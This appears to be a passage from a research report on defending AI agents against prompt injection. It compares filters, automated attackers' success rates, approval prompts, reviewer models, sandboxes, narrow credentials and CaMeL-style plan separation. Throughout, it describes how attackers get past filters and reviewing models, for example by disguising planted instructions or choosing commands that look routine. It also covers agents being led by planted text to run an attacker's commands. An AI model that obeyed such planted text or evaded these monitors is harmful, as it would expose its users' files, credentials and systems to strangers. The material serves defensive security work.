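A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that inspects an email, web page or other tool result before the agent acts on it. If the filter detects a likely injection, the software can remove the text, warn the model or stop the task. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model.

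The simplest filters block known phrases. David C warns against relying on these because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A language model used as a filter handles rewording better, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* says an attacker can disguise an instruction so that the main model can interpret it but the smaller filter cannot. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares filters to the firewalls that protect websites, which can block known attacks but do not replace a secure application.

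False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Radware's researchers found 43 attacks in hidden text among about 143 million GitHub posts. If a filter caught all 43 but flagged 0.1% of harmless posts, it would raise about 143,000 false alarms, or more than 3,000 for every real attack. Few people would keep using an agent that stopped so often for nothing. Developers therefore have to let some suspicious text through, including some attacks.

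Some filters also work much better than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable

Anthropic has published the most detailed robustness figures. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic gave results for repeated attempts and for tests with and without safeguards.

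The September 2026 system card from Anthropic covers Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5. (Anthropic has since released another upgrade, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Test | Scenarios × attempts | Fable 5 alone | Fable 5 with safeguards | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
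|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 40 × 200 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | 110 × 10 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were "probes", Anthropic's name for filters that check tool results for injected instructions. The browser test used automatic mode, which also checks the actions the model proposes, so its results don't show how well the filters work alone.

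In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then ran it unchanged against the newer models. The browser attacks were a fixed set developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

The stronger coding attacker trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it raised the success rate from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but looked more vulnerable against the stronger one, so a low success rate for one automated attacker can be poor evidence of how well a model will resist another.

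Anthropic considers the test "highly permissive" because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and they risk detection each time they try. But some attackers do know the set-up. Cline's issue-sorting agent was part of a public repository, and Khan practised on his own copy without alerting anyone.

### When one safeguard weakens another

The figures labeled "alone" still include Anthropic's filters against misuse. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model received about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1, including all those that led to successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did.

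This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the model answered only the requests that the misuse filter let through. The filter may have blocked the most dangerous attacks because they looked the most like hacking. Anthropic would need to run the test with the filter off to find out.

The combined rate matters more to users, because they get whichever model answers. A safeguard against one danger had replaced a newer model with an older one, which exposed users to a different danger. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

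The probes also worked much better with some models than others. Against the stronger attacker, they stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about 19% of those that would have succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Perhaps the probes tend to miss the kind of attack that fooled Sonnet 5. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the check on proposed actions "independently". But if a harmless-looking command tends to pass both, the chance of getting past both is higher than the product of the chances of getting past each one.

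A small change in settings can affect how often attacks succeed as much as a new filter does. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 3.57% when it did not. Gray Swan also found that some runs labeled in earlier system cards as running without this reasoning had used it, so older comparisons between the two settings are unreliable.

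### Comparisons between developers

The same system card includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 prewritten attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks came from competitions and had worked on several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

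This supports Anthropic's view that its models resist known attacks better than their rivals do. The comparison leaves out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them. The comparison is less informative about determined attackers. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, 15 prewritten attacks had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1, whereas each attempt by the stronger Shade attacker succeeded more than half the time. The two results come from different scenarios, but the gap is too large to ignore.

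TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers wrote to it directly, but failed more often when the attacks came through tools and outside content. An agent that reads strangers' messages faces the second kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues report that slightly under 4% of attempts by GPT-Red, a strong adaptive attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series, so this result is for an older generation.

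### How far models have improved

Some of the improvement has been very fast. In computer use, a single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, 17.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April system card, gives 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview. In browser use, the rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or one case in 148, without safeguards, and from 7.43% to zero with them.

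In coding, by contrast, the published attack success rates appear to have risen. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in the restricted coding environment that VentureBeat described, but later Claude models failed most of the time against the stronger Shade attacker. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on identical tests, and its rate was still so high because the attacker was stronger, so the rise does not show that the models got worse.

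Changes to a benchmark can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September card gives a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also passed some requests to Opus 4.8, which may account for part of the increase.

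### Can the problem be solved inside the model?

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away completely, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. A few months earlier, the security specialist Bruce Schneier had written that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

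The Decoder's headline in 2026 suggested the opposite for browser agents, after attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, however, fixed attacks on the same model succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards, and in none with automatic mode. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%, and a new attacker might do better, as Shade did in coding.

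The two sides are partly answering different questions. David C's argument shows why developers cannot guarantee that an attack will fail, but not how often attacks succeed. A model with no built-in boundary could still resist so reliably that few attackers ever succeed. People have no built-in boundary either, yet a well-trained employee can refuse nearly all fraudulent requests. Falling success rates are good evidence that models can become much harder to attack, which David C does not deny.

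But the comparison with an employee is imperfect, because an attacker can privately test messages thousands of times on copies of many agents and send only the one that works best. That isn't possible with an employee. Automated attackers make this testing easier, and they can improve along with the models they attack.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave some attacks possible. A database never needs to execute what someone types into a web form, but an agent that fixes bugs has to let bug reports influence which commands it runs. If a report contains a plausible but harmful suggestion, the model can correctly identify where the text came from and still act on it. New model designs that enforced the boundary would help against crude attacks, but not necessarily against Tenet's fake error reports.

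### Making attacks uneconomic

Defenses that sometimes fail can still protect people if they make attacking unprofitable. Suppose an attacker spends *F* on developing an attack and sends it to *N* agents at a cost of *c* each. Each message succeeds with probability *p*, and each success is worth *v*. The attacker can expect to profit if:

*N* × *p* × *v* > *F* + *N* × *c*

The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in computer use shows how much *p* can matter. Suppose *F* is $10,000, *c* is a tenth of a cent and *v* is $100. At a success rate of 2.5%, the attacker breaks even after reaching about 4,000 agents. At 0.07%, the attacker has to reach about 145,000. There may not be that many agents with the same weakness, and developers may release a better model before the attacker reaches them all.

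Better models also shorten an attack's useful life. None of the human attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked on GPT-5.6, so an attacker who had paid to develop them would have had to develop new ones. Steady improvement could therefore work well against criminals who send the same message to everyone and make little from each victim.

It works less well for valuable targets. If a success is worth $10,000 instead of $100, the attacker in the example still breaks even after about 1,400 messages at the 0.07% rate. A success against an agent like Cline's, which led to credentials for publishing software to millions of users, could be worth far more.

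The economic argument is also weaker when an attacker can try the same target repeatedly. Against the stronger Shade attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, which raised the average number of attempts per success from about two to about eight. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

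The probes did more against the original attacker, cutting the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 31 to 18 out of 40. If the chance of success had been an independent 2.05% for every attempt in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 within 200 attempts. Instead, its successes were concentrated in those 18 scenarios, and the other 22 withstood every attempt.

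Developers can make repeated attacks harder by watching for failures. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends logging what the model reads and does so that failed tool calls can give an early warning. A company could, for example, block a sender after three suspicious messages, but this does little against someone who practises on a private copy of the system or can open a new account for each message.

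Training and filtering leave *v* almost unchanged, because an attack that gets through can still use everything the agent has permission to use. David C advises considering the worst an outsider could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the organisation could not tolerate that risk, even after reducing it, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

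## Limiting what an agent's commands can do

Even a well-trained model will sometimes propose an attacker's command. Developers can therefore check commands before they run, restrict what commands can reach, or not give the agent a command-execution tool. A check lowers P(permitted | obeyed), the chance that a proposed command gets permission to run. A restriction mostly reduces the harm from a command that runs.

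### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the user stop any attack they recognise, however it fooled the model, but someone has to stay at the computer to answer it. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

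Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by having a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in a low refusal rate, because it used the study to justify making automatic review the default. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

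People may pay more attention when a prompt covers a bigger decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety. Prompts offer no protection where users have turned them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

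### Automatic review by a second model

Automatic review works at the same stage as an approval prompt, but a second model makes the decision. Anthropic added it to Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Simple rules allow edits inside the project and actions that only read files. Shell commands and other riskier actions go to the reviewing model unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. A quick check flags any that might be dangerous, and the reviewer then reasons about those more carefully.

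The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the emails, files or web pages the agent has read, so text planted in those sources can't reach it directly. But this also means the reviewer can't always trace a detail in a command to its source.

Anthropic published these error rates for the first version:

| Type of error | Actions tested | Quick check alone | Full review |
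|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowing an action that went beyond the user's request | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowing data to leave the machine | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step greatly reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Neither set of dangerous actions shows how often the reviewer would allow a command chosen by an outsider, who can pick one that looks routine.

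Later results were better. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers, and testers had refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of these attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing.

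In the test by Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts against each Claude model failed, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without review. The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

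A false-alarm rate of 0.4% means one wrongly blocked action in every 250. When an action is blocked, Claude Code usually looks for another way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

Anthropic still advises people to personally check high-stakes changes to important systems. The reviewer's misses and Rehberger's reported success against automatic mode both support that advice. For everyday commands, though, the evidence favours automatic review over review by a person who has already clicked through dozens of prompts.

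### Tool-call authorisation

Tool-call authorisation can use automatic review or fixed rules. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and planted text cannot change that answer. However, somebody has to write the rules and update them when the agent's work changes. OpenAI advises companies that these controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

Zhao and colleagues tested such rules as part of a two-layer defense for *LivePI*. The first layer searched incoming text for known injection patterns. The second checked whether each proposed action was permitted, using rules that considered the tool, the command's details, its likely effect and any warnings from the first layer. This check could therefore treat a command that inspected a local file differently from one that sent a secret elsewhere. The researchers added seven rules of their own to protect resources such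 as the cryptocurrency wallet.

The defense stopped all 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex before the harmful action ran, whereas 46 succeeded without it. On 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The defense interrupted nine of those calls (1.00%), referring eight to a person and blocking one.

Zhao and colleagues warn that they fitted the defense to the attacks in *LivePI* and tested it with only one model. Unlike a company writing its own rules, they knew which five goals the attackers would pursue. The ordinary tasks also used many tools that the seven added rules didn't cover, so a company with more to protect might see more interruptions.

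The result also depends on people refusing the harmful actions referred to them, and most of Anthropic's paid testers did not refuse such actions. Even so, *LivePI* is good evidence that a few simple rules can protect resources an owner has identified in advance without disrupting ordinary work much.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox works at the last two stages of the attack chain, by making the attacker's command fail or by confining its effects. Its main advantage over the earlier checks is that nobody has to recognise the command as malicious. The stranger's command to create an empty file would still work, but the file would exist only in the sandbox.

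The main drawback of a sandbox is the work of setting it up and maintaining it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any access to the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. A coding agent often needs that access to download packages. A sandbox also can't protect anything the owner connects to it, so an agent with access to the firm's email account can misuse that account from inside the sandbox.

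Few tests measure how much sandboxes reduce attacks on agents, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work and on long experience running other untrusted software in them. Sandboxes also have flaws, including the two in Claude Code's sandbox that the AI Now Institute cited, but developers can usually fix such flaws with an update.

### Narrow credentials and official guidance

Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can do after the command has run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends them. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

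The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and high-impact actions should require new ones.

In the Cline attack, a token that expired at the end of each build would have been useless by the time of the altered release, although a faster attacker could have used it before it expired. These limits give the owner more to set up, and the agent may get stuck when a task needs access that nobody anticipated.

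ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that instructions in phishing emails could make an email agent download malware. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

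The agencies' advice comes from established security practice and includes no new attack tests. Anthropic's study suggests that people are poor at reviewing a long series of approval prompts, but the agencies ask for approval only where a mistake could do serious harm. With fewer prompts, people may read each one more carefully.

The guidance also describes how these controls fail. A list of permitted actions can be incomplete or out of date. Software that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on permissions that should no longer apply. If an organisation separates its agents poorly, an attacker who takes over one can move on to others.

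### Withholding shell access

An agent with no tool for running commands has no direct way to run an attacker's command, even if the model tries to obey it. Cline decided that any replacement for its issue-sorting agent would have no such tool. An agent can sort issues with a tool that only adds one of a few fixed labels, but a coding agent usually needs to run commands.

Developers can sometimes split such work between two agents, one that reads strangers' text and another that runs commands. ASD's ACSC recommends this separation and calls the two roles "Reader" and "Actuator". It helps only if the reader passes on something limited, such as a category or an issue number, because free text may carry the planted instruction with it.

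A developer can justify this defense without measuring an attack success rate, because the model cannot call a tool it doesn't have. But the developer still has to check that none of the remaining tools can start a program or change a file that another program will later run.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, gives developers a simple test of which abilities an agent should have together. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

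- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot reads new messages from various senders, looks through the user's existing mail and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The owner could remove the first by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or the second by giving it a separate mailbox with nothing private in it. The owner could remove the third by letting it write drafts but not send them. This last change would probably keep most of the bot's usefulness, and the owner would have a chance to notice if a planted instruction had led it to include private information in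 a reply.

A command-execution tool on an ordinary computer usually provides both the second and third properties, because commands can read private files and make network requests. Under the rule, an agent with that tool should therefore not read strangers' messages without supervision. Running the tool in a sandbox without private data would remove the second property.

The rule helps find dangerous combinations, but having only two of the properties does not make an agent safe. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any pair "Safe", but an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things might still run a destructive command, even if it has no private data to leak. Evoke Security (2025) quotes Meta's caution that the rule is not "a finish line for mitigating risk".

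### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL is a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text add new actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. It does not see any emails, web pages or other untrusted tool results.
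2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results.
3. When a step requires understanding some text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a particular piece of information, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
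5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the owner's rules and allows or blocks the call.

In the small firm's case, the plan might be to fetch new messages, have the second model choose a folder for each one, and save the attachments there. The stranger's email could get an attachment saved in the wrong folder, but it could not make the agent run a command, because the plan contains no such step and the email cannot add one. CaMeL therefore stops the attack at the stage where the model would act on the message.

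This protection covers the sequence of actions but not the information used in them. For instance, planted text can still supply a false name or affect which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows. The rules in the last step can block some of the harmful results. If the plan includes running whatever command is recommended in an error report, those rules are the only protection left.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out that such designs struggle when the untrusted text specifies the steps to take. This can happen when an agent fixes a bug by following a report, as in Tenet's tests.

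### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent passed work to four specialists. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write instructions for handling a tool's results before it has seen any.

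Other tasks may suit the design better. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the AgentDojo benchmark as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then measured security with a version of AgentDojo for several cooperating agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and set-up, and also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL:

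| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from two older models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had few or no successful attacks to prevent, so there was little or no security gain to weigh against the loss in completed tasks. The benchmark may understate the benefit for these models because its attacks were not adapted to them, and Gray Swan's competition found successful attacks on every model it tested. CaMeL's main advantage is that it does not rely on the model to recognise a new attack.

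Multi-CaMeL, from October 2026, addresses a weakness that appears when one protected agent passes work to another. It keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data separate during the hand-over. This lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds a check of the whole plan before the first step runs. For example, an owner might require that an agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. A program searches the plan for any path that breaks this rule, and the planning model can use the result to correct the plan. This avoids wasting work on a plan that CaMeL would have blocked halfway through. But the check simplifies how the plan's loops behave, so it may reject some safe plans.

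Agents that operate a graphical screen lose much more performance, because they normally look at the screen before deciding each step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planning model prepare in advance for many possible screens. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. Even so, agents using leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

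### Protecting the inbox agent

The small firm could use any of these defenses against the stranger's email:

| Defense | Stage it interrupts | What happens to the stranger's command | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Acting on the message | The email cannot add it to the plan | Some tasks fail |
| No command-execution tool | Proposing the command | The agent has no way to run it | The agent needs other tools for handling files |
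| Approval prompt | Permission check | An employee may refuse it | Interruptions, and someone has to be present |
| Automatic review | Permission check | The reviewing model may block it | Occasional false alarms |
| Authorisation rules | Permission check | A rule blocks it if one applies | Writing and updating the rules |
| Sandbox | Running and having an effect | It fails or affects only the sandbox | Set-up and maintenance |
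| Narrow credentials | Having an effect | It may run but can reach fewer accounts | More credentials to manage |

None of these defenses prevents the stranger from sending the message or the agent from reading it. The firm could block the message by restricting the agent to known senders, but then the agent could not sort enquiries from new customers.

The choice of check can greatly change an attack's chance of success. In the original example, the check allowed 30% of proposed commands, and each message had a 1.2% chance of success. If the firm's employees approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's paid testers (86%) and the other stages stayed the same, the chance would be about 3.5%. With a reviewing model that allowed 11%, as Anthropic's did, the chance would be about 0.44%.

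Over 100 independent messages, the stranger would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once against the employees and a 36% chance against the reviewing model. These figures are rough because the study used clearly dangerous commands in coding work, while a stranger could choose one that looks like ordinary file handling.

The firm can avoid relying on either check, because sorting mail doesn't require shell access. It could give the agent one tool that moves attachments between a few named folders and another that converts them inside a sandbox with no network connection. The agent would still draft replies, but an employee would send them. The stranger could then no longer choose a command for the agent to run. A planted instruction might still make the agent misfile an invoice or put false information in a draft, and a busy employee might send the draft without reading it closely.
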